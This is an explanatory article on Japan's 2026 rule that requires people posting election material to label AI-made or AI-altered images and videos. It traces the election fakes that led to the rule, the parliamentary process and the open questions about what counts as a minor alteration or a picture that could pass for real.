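# Japan's labelling rule for AI-generated election images and videos

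## Online campaigning in Japan and the fakes that led to the rule

From 1 March 2027, anyone in Japan who posts election material online must tell viewers if AI made or altered an image or video in it. The law covers only images and videos that people are liable to mistake for something actually photographed or filmed. The ruling and opposition parties agreed on the labelling requirement in May 2026 and on the bill containing it on 23 June. Parliament enacted the bill in July, in time for the next nationwide unified local elections, which are held every four years, in April 2027.

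### What counts as campaigning, and when

A compulsory line of text about AI is a fairly ordinary requirement for the Public Offices Election Act, the 1950 law to which parliament added the duty as Article 142-5. The Act regulates campaigning in detail. Fukui Prefecture's guide *Election Campaigning* gives the usual reason, that ideally everyone would campaign as they please, but without limits money and power could distort the result and keep out the people voters want. A campaign car may broadcast a candidate's name repeatedly only between eight in the morning and eight in the evening. Campaigning stops on voting day, except for posters already on the official boards and campaign offices at least 300 metres from the polling station, according to Takanezawa Town's *Election Campaigning: What You Can and Cannot Do*. Parliament keeps adding rules. Since 2025 a poster on an official board must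 show the candidate's name legibly, and anyone who uses one to advertise a product risks a fine of up to one million yen, as Shinagawa City's notice on the 2025 amendments explains.

Japanese courts and election officials define campaigning as acts that help to win votes and aim at the victory of a particular candidate in a particular election. The Act permits it only from the day of the official announcement, once a candidate has registered, until the day before the vote. Kariya City's guide *On Election Campaigning* lists campaign periods of 12 days for the lower house of parliament, 17 for the upper house and for governors, 9 for the prefectural assembly, and 7 for the mayor and city council. Campaigning early is an offence. In 2013, Tochigi City told residents that the penalty was up to a year's imprisonment or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, along with suspension of the rights to vote and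 stand for election.

Before the announcement, a would-be candidate may still seek a party's nomination, have posters printed and look for an office to rent, and parties may publicise their policies. The Act treats the candidate's steps as preparation and the parties' publicity as political activity. No clear line separates either from campaigning, so officials judge by an act's timing, manner and other circumstances.

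### The opening of the internet in 2013

Until 2013 the Act kept campaigns off the internet. It allowed campaigners to distribute only the kinds of documents it listed, and text and images on a screen counted as unlisted documents. Candidates and parties therefore had to stop updating their websites, blogs and Twitter accounts when the campaign period began. An amendment ended this restriction on 26 May 2013. In its 2013 notice on the amendment, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said the aims were to provide more information about candidates during the campaign period and to increase voter participation.

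The *Guideline to the Revised Public Offices Election Act* (2013), issued by the negotiating parties' council on internet campaigning, explains that the amendment lets everyone whom the Act allows to campaign use websites, blogs, social media, video sharing, live streaming and any similar means developed later. That includes ordinary voters and foreigners, but not minors, judges or police officers. Someone with no tie to any campaign who edits a clip for a favourite candidate and posts it during the campaign period is campaigning lawfully. Much of the difficulty with AI fakes follows from this choice, because the people who can make and spread campaign videos are no longer limited to a few hundred registered candidates and their staff.

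The drafters were more cautious about email and paid online advertising. They reserved campaign email for candidates and parties because they thought its privacy made smears and impersonation easier. They also worried that voters would accidentally break the complicated rules on who may receive it, an offence punishable by up to two years' imprisonment. Messages sent through Facebook or the chat service LINE did not count as email, so a voter could send friends an appeal for a candidate on LINE but could not forward them the candidate's own email. The 2026 law abolishes the special rules for email. Paid campaign advertising online stayed illegal in 2013, except that parties could buy advertisements linking directly to their campaign websites.

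The 2013 reform included a rule that looks very much like a forerunner of the AI label. Anyone who posts election material on the web must display contact details, such as an email address, the address of a reply form or a Twitter username. The council on internet campaigning expected this to make people answer for what they posted and to deter smears and impersonation to some degree. Parliament attached no penalty to the rule. The labelling duty likewise requires the person posting to display a line of information, with no fine for leaving it out.

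### Helping one candidate, or only harming another

The contact duty applied both to material meant to get a candidate elected and to material meant only to defeat one, and the labelling duty also keeps these two categories separate. The distinction goes back to a 1930 ruling by the Great Court of Judicature, then Japan's highest court. On the reading that follows from that ruling, campaigning means seeking someone's victory. A video urging voters to reject candidate A is therefore campaign material, subject to all the rules on campaigning, if the person posting it wants candidate B elected, but not if that person only wants A to lose. General comment on politics falls into neither category.

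The distinction depends on a motive that outsiders can rarely see. It also meant that material against a candidate, in this strict sense, escaped restrictions that applied even to a polite appeal for votes. Before 2013 the Act did not regulate such material as campaigning, and that year's reform added only the contact duty. A labelling rule limited to campaign material would have missed videos that purely attack a candidate, or at least given their makers a defence. The ministry's outline of the 2026 law therefore lists both campaign material and material against a candidate that someone distributes between the official announcement and voting day.

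### The Information Distribution Platform Act before 2026

The 2026 package also amended the Information Distribution Platform Act, which deals with posts that violate somebody's rights, typically through defamation. The act began as a statute limiting the liability of internet providers. Under that statute, a provider that received a complaint could ask the author of the post to consent to its removal and wait seven days for a reply. The 2013 reform cut the wait to two days for complaints from a candidate or party. It also freed providers from liability if, after such a complaint, they removed election material without asking the author first, provided the material lacked correct contact details. A later revision, in force since April 2025, gave the law its present name and placed further duties on large platforms, which the internal affairs minister designates by size. They had to offer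 a channel for removal requests, decide on requests promptly, publish their standards for removal and report once a year on how they handled such cases. According to the ministry's summary of the 2026 law, parliament added a section on elections to that yearly report. The earlier version did not cover fakes that wronged nobody in particular, such as an invented crowd cheering for a candidate.

### Hyogo in 2024 and the upper house election of 2025

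False information spread on social media during the November 2024 election for governor of Hyogo, the prefecture around Kobe. The ruling and opposition parties considered the problem serious enough to open talks on stricter rules, according to a Jiji Press report in The Nation, *Japanese parties Struggling with false info on social media* (2025). Those talks led to the labelling duty. *Election Social Media Bill to Pass on the 13th* (2026), in the local newspaper Kobe Shimbun, also traces the 2026 law to Hyogo. Both reports describe the problem generally as rumour and false information on social media, and AI entered the debate later.

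The first attempt at a law came in February 2025, when the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which led the government, proposed a revision to clarify the responsibilities of social media companies. Lawmakers shelved the discussions in that session over worries about freedom of expression and political activity, so the old rules still applied in the upper house election of 20 July 2025.

Two fakes from that campaign show how varied the cases called false information are. One post carried a video and the claim that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had threatened a newscaster, warning them not to mess with him, during a commercial break on a Nippon Television programme on 1 July. The Japan Fact-check Center, a nonprofit organisation, rated the post false and found that the video came from edited footage. The other fake was a YouTube video with an AI-generated voice. One candidate, a sitting upper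 house member from the Constitutional Democratic Party, then the main opposition party, complained on social media that the voice resembled their own and was saying things they had never said. The public evidence in this case is the candidate's complaint, not a fact-checker's finding. The Nation gives no viewing figures for either video.

The government and parties could do little about false posts that summer. The internal affairs minister, Seiichiro Murakami, asked social media companies to take measures. The Democratic Party for the People used AI to find false posts and published corrections on its website, and Komeito, the LDP's coalition partner, introduced an AI fact-checking service. An LDP official conceded that "monitoring all social media platforms is an overwhelming task."

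The labelling rule would not have applied to the Ishiba video if its maker used ordinary editing software, because the rule covers AI-generated material. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to the imitated voice, since it covers images and video, and a cloned voice may accompany genuine pictures.

### The lower house election of early 2026

By the next national election, AI fakes were reaching a large audience. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, also of the LDP, had called a snap lower-house election, which was officially announced on 27 January 2026 and held on 8 February. On 28 January, somebody posted a video on X that looked like a series of street interviews. In it, AI-generated elderly women said that a speech by "Sanae-chan" had stirred them and that they would clear the way for her. By 4 February the video had 1.84 million views and more than 20,000 likes, according to *Can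 Smear Videos Be Rooted Out of Elections?* (J-CAST News, 2026), which draws on reporting by the Asahi newspaper.

The clip showed fake supporters of Prime Minister Takaichi, though news reports and summaries sometimes describe it as a fake video of Takaichi herself. The difference matters for the law. The clip fabricated public support for her without attributing false statements to her or attacking a rival, so it is hard to see who could have brought a complaint about it.

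The original video carried a notice that AI had made it. Its maker had therefore done roughly what the labelling duty asks, a year early and with no legal requirement to do so. Within a week, by 3 February, the original was no longer online and a copy without the notice was circulating. Parliament's response is to place the duty on the distributor, the person who puts the material before others, so someone who reposts a copy without the notice may also have to label it. It is unclear whether such people will comply.

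At the end of January, a second fake imitated an official election broadcast of the Centrist Reform Alliance, an opposition party. In it, the party's two leaders, Yoshihiko Noda and Tetsuo Saito, knock over their desk and dance holding fans. The video drew more than a million views on X in a day. Perhaps few viewers thought the dancing was real, and the view count is a poor guide to how many people were fooled because it only measures how often the video appeared on screens. The same caution applies to the street interviews.

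There was probably more than one clip of fake interviews. The OECD's incident record *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026) describes videos and images of invented street interviews supporting a candidate, which spread widely enough that fact-checking organisations warned the public. The record is weak evidence on its own because software wrote the summary from a news article, but it is consistent with the Japanese reporting.

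Some of the people behind such clips may have had no political purpose. An article in The Japan Times, summarised by the Business & Human Rights Centre in *Calls to strengthen social media measures against msinformation during election periods* (2026), argues that elections offer a topical subject to anyone seeking advertising income, because platforms such as YouTube and TikTok pay accounts that attract many views and generative AI has made realistic video cheap to produce. In the article, a professor at the International University of Japan proposed that platforms consider suspending payments for sensational content at election time. That would target the financial motive, which a label doesn't affect unless labelled videos earn less. The profit motive also makes the Act harder to apply, because its definition of campaigning depends on seeking someone's victory, and a person who posts a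 flattering fake purely for the views is not obviously doing that.

### The smear-video allegations

In late April 2026, while the parties were negotiating, the weekly magazine Shukan Bunshun began a series of reports about Prime Minister Takaichi's camp. It alleged that her state-paid first secretary and others had made videos attacking her rivals and spread them through anonymous accounts. The reports cover the LDP leadership race of October 2025, which Takaichi won, and the lower house election of February 2026. In the leadership race the targets included Shinjiro Koizumi, now defence minister, whom the videos called "incapable" and a "puppet of hereditary politics", according to a Kyodo News report in The Star, *Japan PM Takaichi denies online smear campaign against opponents by her camp* (2026). The magazine cited emails and audio recordings, and alleged that the team had used AI to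 mass-produce the videos.

Takaichi denied it from the start. On 8 May she told parliament that, according to her staff, they had shared no negative information or video about other candidates, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan PM Takaichi Denies Sharing Defamatory Videos on Rivals*. She also said at first that her secretary and the man who made the videos did not know each other, but recordings then came out, allegedly of an online meeting between the two men. The opposition pressed her until she listened to the recordings, and she said the voice "sounded unnatural", according to Jiji Press's *PM Takaichi Faces Challenges from Defamatory Video Scandal* (2026).

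The video maker, Ken Matsui, the 33-year-old head of an IT firm, then gave his account under his own name. In an interview published on 8 June as *Man admits creating videos critical of Japan PM rivals in LDP election* (2026), he told Kyodo News that a secretary of Takaichi had consulted him on how to "reverse" Koizumi's lead in the leadership race, and that he had made videos criticising her rivals after an aide asked for help. *Takaichi Denies Making Smear Videos* (2026), by the Chinese commentary account Wenxin Dongcha, adds, citing the interview, that 1,000 to 1,500 videos were made with Matsui's own generative AI software and spread through about 300 accounts. Those figures are second-hand and rest on Matsui's word.

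By mid-June the prime minister had to correct statements she had made in parliament, J-CAST News reported in *Prime Minister Takaichi's Repeated "Boomerangs"* (2026). On 22 June she conceded in writing to a Communist lawmaker that an earlier answer had been wrong, according to *Smear Videos by the Takaichi Camp* (2026) in Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper. A Kyodo poll published the day before found that 49.7 percent of respondents were dissatisfied with her explanation and 38.9 percent thought she had explained enough, according to Xinhua's *Japan PM faces backlash after saying smear video questions cut into work* (2026).

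The secretary, Tsuyoshi Kinoshita, responded on 22 July in a written statement to the chairman of the lower house Budget Committee. He admitted having an online meeting with the man but said he did not clearly remember him. He denied making, spreading or requesting defamatory videos, Jiji Press reported in *PM Takaichi's Secretary Denies Creating Defamatory Videos* (2026). He was also alleged to have sent emails during the lower house campaign ordering videos and thanking their producer. Xinhua's *Japanese PM Takaichi submits statement over smear video scandal, criticized for denial* (2026) quotes his reply, "I have found no such records, nor do I recall any such thing." Xinhua is Chinese state media and is selective about which critics of Takaichi it quotes, but its account of the statement agrees with Jiji's.

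As of 23 July 2026, both sides accepted that a meeting had taken place. Matsui says that it led to a request for help and to the videos, but Kinoshita denies making any such request. The opposition wanted to question Kinoshita in parliament, which a written statement did not allow.

*Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) presents the new rules as following these allegations. They did come later, and the scandal probably made it no easier for any party to oppose a rule on AI videos, but the talks were well over a year old when the first report appeared. The rule also would not have covered all the alleged videos. The presidency of the LDP is a party post, not a public office, so the Public Offices Election Act does not govern the contest for it, and no video about Koizumi in 2025 would have needed a label. Only the alleged videos from the February 2026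 election belong to the kind of contest that the rule covers. Even there, a label would show that AI made the pictures, but not who ordered the video, which is the point in dispute.

### How much of the false material came from AI

Nobody seems to have published a count that separates AI-made fakes from edited footage and rumour in any of these elections. View counts exist for a few clips that journalists noticed because they were popular. The Japan Times article cites a 2024 study in which 51.5 percent of people believed false news to be true, but that figure covers all false news, not just AI-made fakes. Judging by the known cases, AI's role seems to have grown between 2024 and 2026, but there are too few cases to estimate its share.

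The labelling rule covers only some of this material. It fits the invented street interviews well, and the dancing party leaders too if AI produced them and viewers could mistake them for real. Written rumours, like those that can spread in a governor's election, need no label, and neither does genuine footage that someone has cut by hand to reverse its meaning. The authorities can use older laws against these. The Public Offices Election Act already makes it an offence to publish false information to keep a candidate from winning, and the Penal Code punishes defamation and insult. The 2026 law adds a general responsibility for everyone who uses the internet in connection with an election not to harm its fairness by publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about candidates, whatever tool they used.

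## From the May 2026 agreement to the July 2026 law

Parliament took less than three weeks to pass the labelling duty because the parties had already agreed on its main terms. In mid-May they expected social media companies to label AI content, but by mid-June they had decided that the people who post it should label it instead.

### The cross-party council

The parties negotiated in a council on election campaigns that included both the ruling and opposition camps. At first the council relied on persuasion, issuing a message in the first half of 2025 on how people should use social media in elections and on "two-horsepower" campaigning, in which one candidate runs mainly to help another. After that July's upper house election, *Emergency Proposal on Securing Fair and Proper Elections* (2025) said the message had not solved the problem and called on the government and parliament to take thorough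 measures soon. It also complained about people who post extreme or unverified content at election time to collect views and income.

Governors also pressed for new rules, and they had a stake in the matter because the Hyogo election that prompted the talks was a governor's race. In October 2025, the National Governors' Association set up a study group on election rules, including those for internet campaigning. The group reported in April 2026, and the association then asked the government and others for new rules on social media, according to its statement on the passage of the law (2026).

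Nine parties reached the council's first agreement on 14 May 2026. A photograph in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to oblige social media operators to combat fake info* (2026) shows Ichiro Aisawa, an LDP lawmaker, speaking at that meeting. The article attributes the agreement to the parties jointly and does not attribute any particular proposal to him.

The council announced joint positions, so it is hard to trace what each party wanted. The LDP initially focused, in February 2025, on the responsibilities of social media companies. The Communist Party wanted looser rules on campaigning in general, and argued for them in public when the bill reached parliament. For most of the other parties, the best evidence of what they wanted is whether they put their names to the bill.

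### 14 May: labels from the platforms

The agreement of 14 May was mainly about companies. Social media operators would have to reduce the harm from false information and slander during elections, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Oblige Social Media Operators to Combat Fake Info*. The parties expected them, for example, to stop paying rewards to users and to handle deletion requests better. Operators would also assess how far they had carried out such measures and publish the results.

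The planned law would also have made operators label AI-generated content on their platforms. Jiji's report mentions no exception for cartoons or other obviously artificial pictures. This duty would have been burdensome because platforms usually don't know how a user made a video. They would have had to detect AI content themselves or rely on uploaders to tell them. But they could have labelled fakes whose makers did not intend to admit to them.

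After the meeting, the parties asked the Legislative Bureau of the House of Representatives, the lower house's drafting office, to start writing a bill. The bill therefore came from lawmakers, not the cabinet. In committee, Eikei Suzuki, an LDP member who had sponsored the bill, answered the Communist Party's questions about what it meant.

### 27 May: a narrower rule, and penalties left open

Less than two weeks later, on 27 May, the parties agreed on the labelling duty in nearly final form. It would apply to videos and images related to election campaigns that people might mistake for real. Content that viewers could clearly identify as AI-made would need no label. The proposed label read "AI-created", according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections*.

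Jiji doesn't say who would have to attach the label. It separately lists the platforms' obligations, which are to take measures against the spread of false information and to disclose their efforts yearly, and labelling is not among them. The parties may have decided by then to no longer require platforms to do the labelling, or they may have left the question to the drafters.

The same agreement included a ban on harming the fairness of elections by spreading false information about candidates online. The parties had not decided whether to punish offenders. Jiji mentions this directly after the ban, so the undecided penalty may have been more for falsehoods than for missing labels. A penalty for breaking the ban would have extended the existing offence of publishing falsehoods to defeat a candidate, while punishing someone for an unlabelled but otherwise harmless video would have been new.

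The parties had little time to debate the rule. The parliamentary session was due to end in July, and they wanted the rule in force for the unified local elections the following spring.

### The June outline: labels from users

A draft outline of the legislation became public on 12 June, when Kyodo News reported on it in *Parties' Draft Outline Makes Measures against False Information on Social Media a Duty* (2026). Jiji Press gave more details the next day in *Japan Eyes Responsibility of Social Media Users during Elections* (2026). In a clear departure from the plan of 14 May, the outline would require users to attach warning labels when they posted AI-generated videos or images that others might take for genuine.

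The outline also framed the ban on falsehoods as a responsibility of social media users. Jiji presented this as an idea the parties were still considering, although their 27 May agreement already contained a similar ban. The outline set a starting date of 1 March 2027.

None of these reports explains why the parties moved the labelling duty from platforms to users. One likely reason is that someone who generates a video knows that AI made it and can easily add a line of text saying so. But the duty then depends on the honesty of the person posting, and those who set out to deceive voters have the most reason to leave the label off. Free speech may also have played a part. Hürriyet Daily News reported that, according to government officials, the drafting had to balance free speech against the protection of elections.

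### The bill of 24 June

The parties agreed on the finished bill on 23 June, and six of them submitted it the next day. Jiji Press' *Ruling, Opposition Parties Submit Bills on Social Media Use* (2026) lists the sponsors as the LDP, its coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, and four opposition parties: the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and Team Mirai. The Communist Party did not sponsor the bill but later voted for it.

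The same Jiji report, from 24 June, says operators would have to label AI-generated videos and pictures clearly. The Mainichi's *Japan parties submit bill to regulate social media in elections* (2026) describes the same bill but puts the duty on users. This agrees with the enacted text, which places the duty on the distributor, according to the ministry's outline of the law. Jiji itself wrote two days later that users would have to disclose AI-generated images. Its earlier wording seems to come from the May plan, since no report mentions an amendment that could have moved the duty in between.

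The bill was broader than the May agreement because it covered images that AI had modified as well as those it had created. Reports in May had mentioned only AI-created images. Many phones and editing programs use AI to touch up ordinary photographs, so the broader wording could have covered many harmless images. The final text exempts alterations that are minor by ordinary social standards.

The law is less specific than the May agreement about what platforms must do. The parties had named stopping reward payments on 14 May, but the ministry's summary of the law does not list this as a requirement. Large platforms must instead take whatever measures are necessary given the nature of their service. The internal affairs minister publishes guidelines on what those measures should be.

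By the time of the committee debate, the parties had also decided against penalties. A Communist lawmaker who criticised the ban on falsehoods acknowledged on 25 June that it carried none, and the labelling duty has none either.

### The votes

The lower house's Special Committee on Political Reform approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, one day after the parties had submitted it. The committee also adopted a supplementary resolution, a statement of what lawmakers expect from the government that does not bind it in law. As Jiji Press' *Lower House Panel OKs Bills on Social Media Use* reports, the resolution asked the internal affairs minister to list specific examples of what platforms should do. It suggested

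- suspending monetization, meaning payments to accounts for the views they attract
- labelling accounts that earn money in this way
- detecting AI-generated content and telling users about it
- giving priority to reliable information, for instance from official websites.

The third suggestion brings back part of the 14 May plan. Platforms have no statutory duty to label AI content, but the minister's guidelines may still encourage them to find it and notify their users. If the minister takes up the suggestion and a platform's detection works, the platform could notify users about a fake that its distributor did not label.

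The full lower house passed the bill on 26 June, and the upper house followed in July.

| Date | Who voted | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Lower house Special Committee on Political Reform | Unanimous approval |
| 26 June | Full lower house | Approval by majority |
| 10 July | Upper house Special Committee on Political Reform | Approval by majority, with Communist support |
| 13 July | Full upper house | Approval, which enacted the law |

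The committee vote on 25 June was unanimous, but the lower house passed the bills by majority vote the next day, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Lower House OKs Bills to Regulate Social Media in Elections*. Shimbun Akahata reports another majority vote in the upper house committee. Neither report gives the vote count, the opponents' names or their reasons. On the final vote, Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bills to Fight Election Misinformation* reports only that the upper house approved the legislation.

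Every party that voted in the lower house committee backed the bill, so those who opposed it in the full chamber a day later, on 26 June, were most likely independents or members of small parties without a seat on the committee. It is possible but less likely that a lawmaker broke with their own party. In the upper house, at least one committee member must have declined to support the bill. The Communists criticised the bill but voted for it.

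### Why the Communist Party supported the bill

The Communist Party agreed with the sponsors that false information threatens fair elections, but it blamed much of the problem on Japan's strict campaign law. Tetsuya Shiokawa argued for the party in the lower house committee on 25 June that false claims stay online unanswered while the Public Offices Election Act restricts how candidates can rebut them in person. Shimbun Akahata reports that he wanted to bring back public meetings at which rival candidates speak in turn, review the rules on debates held through the media, and end the ban on door-to-door canvassing. He also wanted to fundamentally review the limits on distributing printed and other campaign material, and to reconsider the length of campaigns. Suzuki, the bill's sponsor, replied that he would like to keep discussing these matters.

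This argument has some merit in local elections. A campaign for mayor can last only a week, so a candidate who discovers a fake halfway through has very little time to meet voters and answer it. But since 2013 candidates have been free to reply online, where the fakes spread. More meetings and debates would help voters who attend or watch them, but they are less certain to reach people who saw a false clip on their phones and took no further interest in the election.

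One of Shiokawa's two objections to the bill itself was that the executive in a parliamentary democracy should not draw up guidelines touching on campaign content. The concern is understandable because the internal affairs minister belongs to a cabinet whose parties are competing in the same elections. Suzuki answered that the cross-party council would discuss the guidelines and that the minister would base them on what the parties agreed. This was a political promise, and the ministry's summary of the law gives the task to the minister without mentioning a role for the council.

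Shiokawa's other objection was that a ban on false information, even one without a penalty, might discourage voters from campaigning at all. Someone unsure whether a claim about a candidate is accurate may post nothing. He was criticising the general responsibility of internet users, not the labelling duty. The labelling duty is easier to defend on this point because people can still post an image if they disclose how it was made.

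Taku Yamazoe spoke in favour of the bill on behalf of the Communist Party in the upper house committee on 10 July. He called the existing limits on campaigning "unjustly too strict" and said that voters also needed fact-checking to help them judge. He demanded a full investigation of the smear-video allegations against Prime Minister Takaichi's camp, arguing that parties and candidates who publish falsehoods bear a heavy political responsibility.

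Yamazoe also asked whether the "necessary measures" required of platforms included limits on monetization. Suzuki did not commit himself and said the council would discuss what the guidelines should contain. Yamazoe favoured such limits because they do not directly restrict campaigning or political activity. A person who loses the income from a video can still publish it. The limits therefore appealed to a party that wanted both action against false information and more freedom for voters.

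### Enactment and what remained to be done

The day after the final vote, Internal Affairs Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi called the new rules "extremely important" for the fairness of elections. The National Governors' Association thanked parliament and said the law reflected its requests. It also asked the government to consider further measures after seeing how the law worked.

The law contains several provisions that have little to do with AI. It ends the special rules for campaign email and calls for a review, about a year after promulgation, of online voting for Japanese citizens abroad. It also calls for a review of how to deal with people who disrupt street speeches. In May the parties had been considering measures against loud interference with campaigns, but they postponed a decision.

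The labelling duty's first large test will be the unified local elections in April 2027. Prefectures and the biggest cities will vote on 11 April and other municipalities on 25 April, under a special law that the upper house passed unanimously on 11 November 2026 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, *Special Law on Dates of Unified Local Elections Enacted*, 2026). Campaigns for governor last 17 days, so they should open around 25 March, a little over three weeks after the labelling duty takes effect.

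## Which images and videos need a label

Article 142-5, as enacted, requires anyone who distributes election material over the internet to make sure viewers can see on their screens that AI made or altered an image or video in it. No label is necessary if the alteration is minor by ordinary social standards, or if there is no risk that people will mistake the image or video for something actually photographed or filmed. The article applies to campaign material and, from the official announcement through voting day, to material against a candidate.

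An image or video needs no label if it meets either exemption, but the one for minor changes covers only alterations. A picture that AI generates from scratch can't qualify, however trivial it is, because there is no original to compare it with. For example, a candidate who puts a photorealistic AI-generated rice field behind a slogan needs to label it, but one who photographs a real rice field and has AI brighten the sky probably doesn't.

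The parties' May agreement included the label "AI-created", but the enacted article prescribes no wording, size or position. It requires only that the viewer's screen correctly show that AI made or altered the image. The ministry's comparison of the old and new provisions shows that the drafters reused this wording from the older duty to display contact details. "Made or altered with AI" should work for any picture, while "AI-created" is arguably incorrect for a real photograph that AI has only altered. An invisible watermark can't satisfy the duty because it doesn't appear on the screen. The notice also has to concern the particular image, so a notice that "some pictures" in a post come from AI is risky if nine out of ten are genuine.

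### What counts as AI

The article takes its definition of "AI-related technology" from Article 2 of Japan's 2025 law to promote AI research and the use of AI, which Japanese Law Translation (2025) publishes in English. The definition covers the technology needed to replace, by artificial means, the human intellectual abilities of cognition, inference and judgement. It also covers technology for information systems that use such methods to process an input and output the result. In the Japanese original, the technology clearly replaces the human abilities, although the English version reads as if something were replacing "intellectual abilities for human cognition". An image generator easily fits the definition because it processes a written request or a photograph and outputs a picture.

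The limits of the definition are harder to identify. Parliament wrote it for a law that promotes AI, where a broad definition did little harm because ordinary citizens are only asked to try to learn about AI and cooperate with government measures. Under Article 142-5, the same words determine who has a duty during an election.

In January 2025 the Cabinet Office explained the definition to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills. The Cabinet Office said the bill was mainly about general-purpose AI rather than AI that specialises in one task, so the definition refers to human thinking in general. Japan's road vehicle law, by contrast, defines self-driving equipment by the driver's abilities that it replaces. But the Cabinet Office also gave machine learning and deep learning as examples of AI-related technology, along with chips that speed up the training of AI systems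 and watermarks that identify AI-generated content. These examples suit a plan for promoting research, but they are of little help in deciding which photographs need a label.

Phone cameras are the most common difficulty. Daisuke Furuta, editor of the Japan Fact-check Center, points out in *Did the Flood of AI Slop Move the US Midterms?* (2026) that some phones apply AI corrections as they take a picture. The Cabinet Office's explanation gives only weak support to the argument that such a correction falls outside the definition because it does a single narrow job. The explanation is qualified by the word "mainly", and the enacted definition does not exclude single-task programs. Software that detects a face and sets its brightness replaces a small part of the photographer's judgement. Many such programs also rely on machine learning, which the explanation names.

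Japan's definition of AI has no obvious lower limit, since even an old-fashioned automatic brightness button makes a judgement of sorts. This is a common problem. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel (2025) reviewed one hundred definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and found most of them inapplicable, vague or overinclusive. A quarter of the jurisdictions had definitions broad enough to include a sundial. Japan's definition does require technology that replaces human intellectual abilities, but a pocket calculator arguably meets that requirement too.

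The definition therefore excludes little everyday digital photography, which is kept out of the rule mostly by the exemption for minor alterations. Hiring a lookalike, painting a rival out of a photograph by hand and building a scene in conventional computer graphics are all clearly outside the definition. However realistic the result, it needs no label, even though the same picture from an AI generator would. Because the rule depends on the tool used, honest distributors can apply it easily, but skilled forgers can still use older methods without a label.

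### When an alteration is minor

The exemption for minor alterations depends on what changed in the picture, not on how powerful the AI program was. Ordinary social standards determine whether a change is minor, so the opinion of people in general counts, not that of the candidate or a software engineer. The ministry's summary repeats the phrase about social standards but gives no example of a minor alteration.

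A change can be minor because it affects few pixels or because it makes little difference to what voters would conclude from the picture. Replacing a grey sky with a blue one affects half the photograph but not what voters would conclude about the candidate. Adding a small badge of an extremist group to a rival's lapel could ruin the rival's campaign, even though it affects almost none of the photograph. A law about elections would be strange if it required a label for the sky but not the badge, so the better reading is that significance counts for more than size. The bill's stated reason, printed with the enacted text, is only that lawmakers needed to respond to how people use the internet in elections, which doesn't settle the matter.

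A dispute on the night of the US midterm elections in November 2026 shows how hard it can be to classify even a simple edit. Furuta, drawing on the investigative newsletter Indicator, recounts that the journalist Olivia Reingold posted a photograph on X showing a woman's feet at a Democratic rally in Michigan. A fashion reporter noticed that the Chanel bag did not match any real model and that the Valentino shoes were oddly shaped. Another journalist ran the picture through a detection tool and accused Reingold of using an AI image without saying so. Reingold replied that she had used ChatGPT only to brighten and sharpen it.

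Indicator's Craig Silverman compared the original with the edited version and found that ChatGPT had also distorted the image. But he questioned whether the label "AI-generated" was accurate, since the original was a photograph. Aric Toler of The New York Times similarly observed that supposedly harmless AI edits can give skin and backgrounds an artificial texture and change objects in the image.

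Furuta asks whether a change like this would be minor under the Japanese law. Since the exemption depends on the content of the alteration, the answer would probably depend on the result, not on Reingold's intention. A slightly wrong handbag seems minor by most people's standards, unless the handbag itself is in dispute. If the same request to brighten a picture had changed the words on a protester's sign or the face of the person next to the candidate, the exemption would be much harder to claim. A careful distributor therefore has to compare the finished picture with the original, even after asking for a harmless edit.

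A program that redraws a whole photograph to brighten it technically creates a new picture. If the law treated that picture as "made" with AI, the exemption for minor alterations would not apply, and two pictures that looked the same could have different legal status because of how the software worked. It seems more sensible to treat the result as an altered photograph as long as it still recognisably reproduces the original. The article has no rule for distinguishing pictures made with AI from photographs altered with it.

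Detection software won't settle these disputes either. Google's SynthID Detector looks for an invisible watermark that participating companies add to pictures their tools produce. In Reingold's case, it correctly reported that OpenAI's tools had made or edited the photograph. Furuta explains that the result would have been the same if ChatGPT had added a person to the scene, because the watermark shows that the tool was used, not how much it changed. The original photograph is better evidence, but usually only the photographer has it.

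### When a picture could pass for a photograph

The enacted text keeps the main test of the May agreement, which is whether people might mistake a picture for a real photograph or film. According to Jiji Press, the agreement also excluded content that people could clearly identify as using AI, but the law does not repeat those words. Some content is neither clearly AI-made nor likely to be mistaken for a photograph, such as an AI-made watercolour of a candidate. Viewers may well think that a person painted it, but nobody will think that a camera took it, so it needs no label under the enacted text.

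The wording is a little awkward for altered photographs, because a camera did take the original, and a viewer who thinks the picture is a photograph is in one sense right. The viewer's mistake must be to think that the camera recorded what the picture now shows. Otherwise, altered photographs would hardly ever need a label, and the words "or altered" would have little purpose.

The article doesn't specify whose mistake counts. Someone who enlarges a picture on a computer may notice a six-fingered hand that someone scrolling quickly on a phone will miss. There is a decent argument for counting hurried viewers, because the exemption applies only if there is no risk of a mistake, and a risk exists even if most people see through the fake. Hurried viewers are also plausibly the people fakes deceive most often.

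But some people will believe almost anything, and if their mistakes counted, very little photorealistic humour would be exempt. The exemption for minor alterations refers to ordinary social standards, and it would be odd to judge a retouched photograph by what people generally think and a fake one by what the most gullible person thinks. The humour exemption doesn't mention social standards, but that seems too little evidence that the drafters left them out on purpose, particularly as the parties agreed on the text so quickly.

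The most workable standard is probably whether an ordinary voter would think the image or video was real when viewing it in the usual way, for a few seconds on a small screen. This standard would require labels on fakes that only a close inspection would expose, but not on obvious absurdities. Courts have not yet applied the rule, so this is an interpretation.

It is also uncertain whether the surrounding text affects the need for a label. A caption calling a realistic video a joke may keep viewers of that post from mistaking it for real, but the video can easily be shared without the caption, as the fake street interviews were in early 2026. Letting captions decide is also somewhat circular, because a caption reading "made with AI" would remove the risk of a mistake, and with it the duty to include the caption. It makes more sense to judge whether a label is needed from the image or video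 alone, and to treat any caption as a possible way of fulfilling the duty.

### True pictures that need a label, false ones that don't

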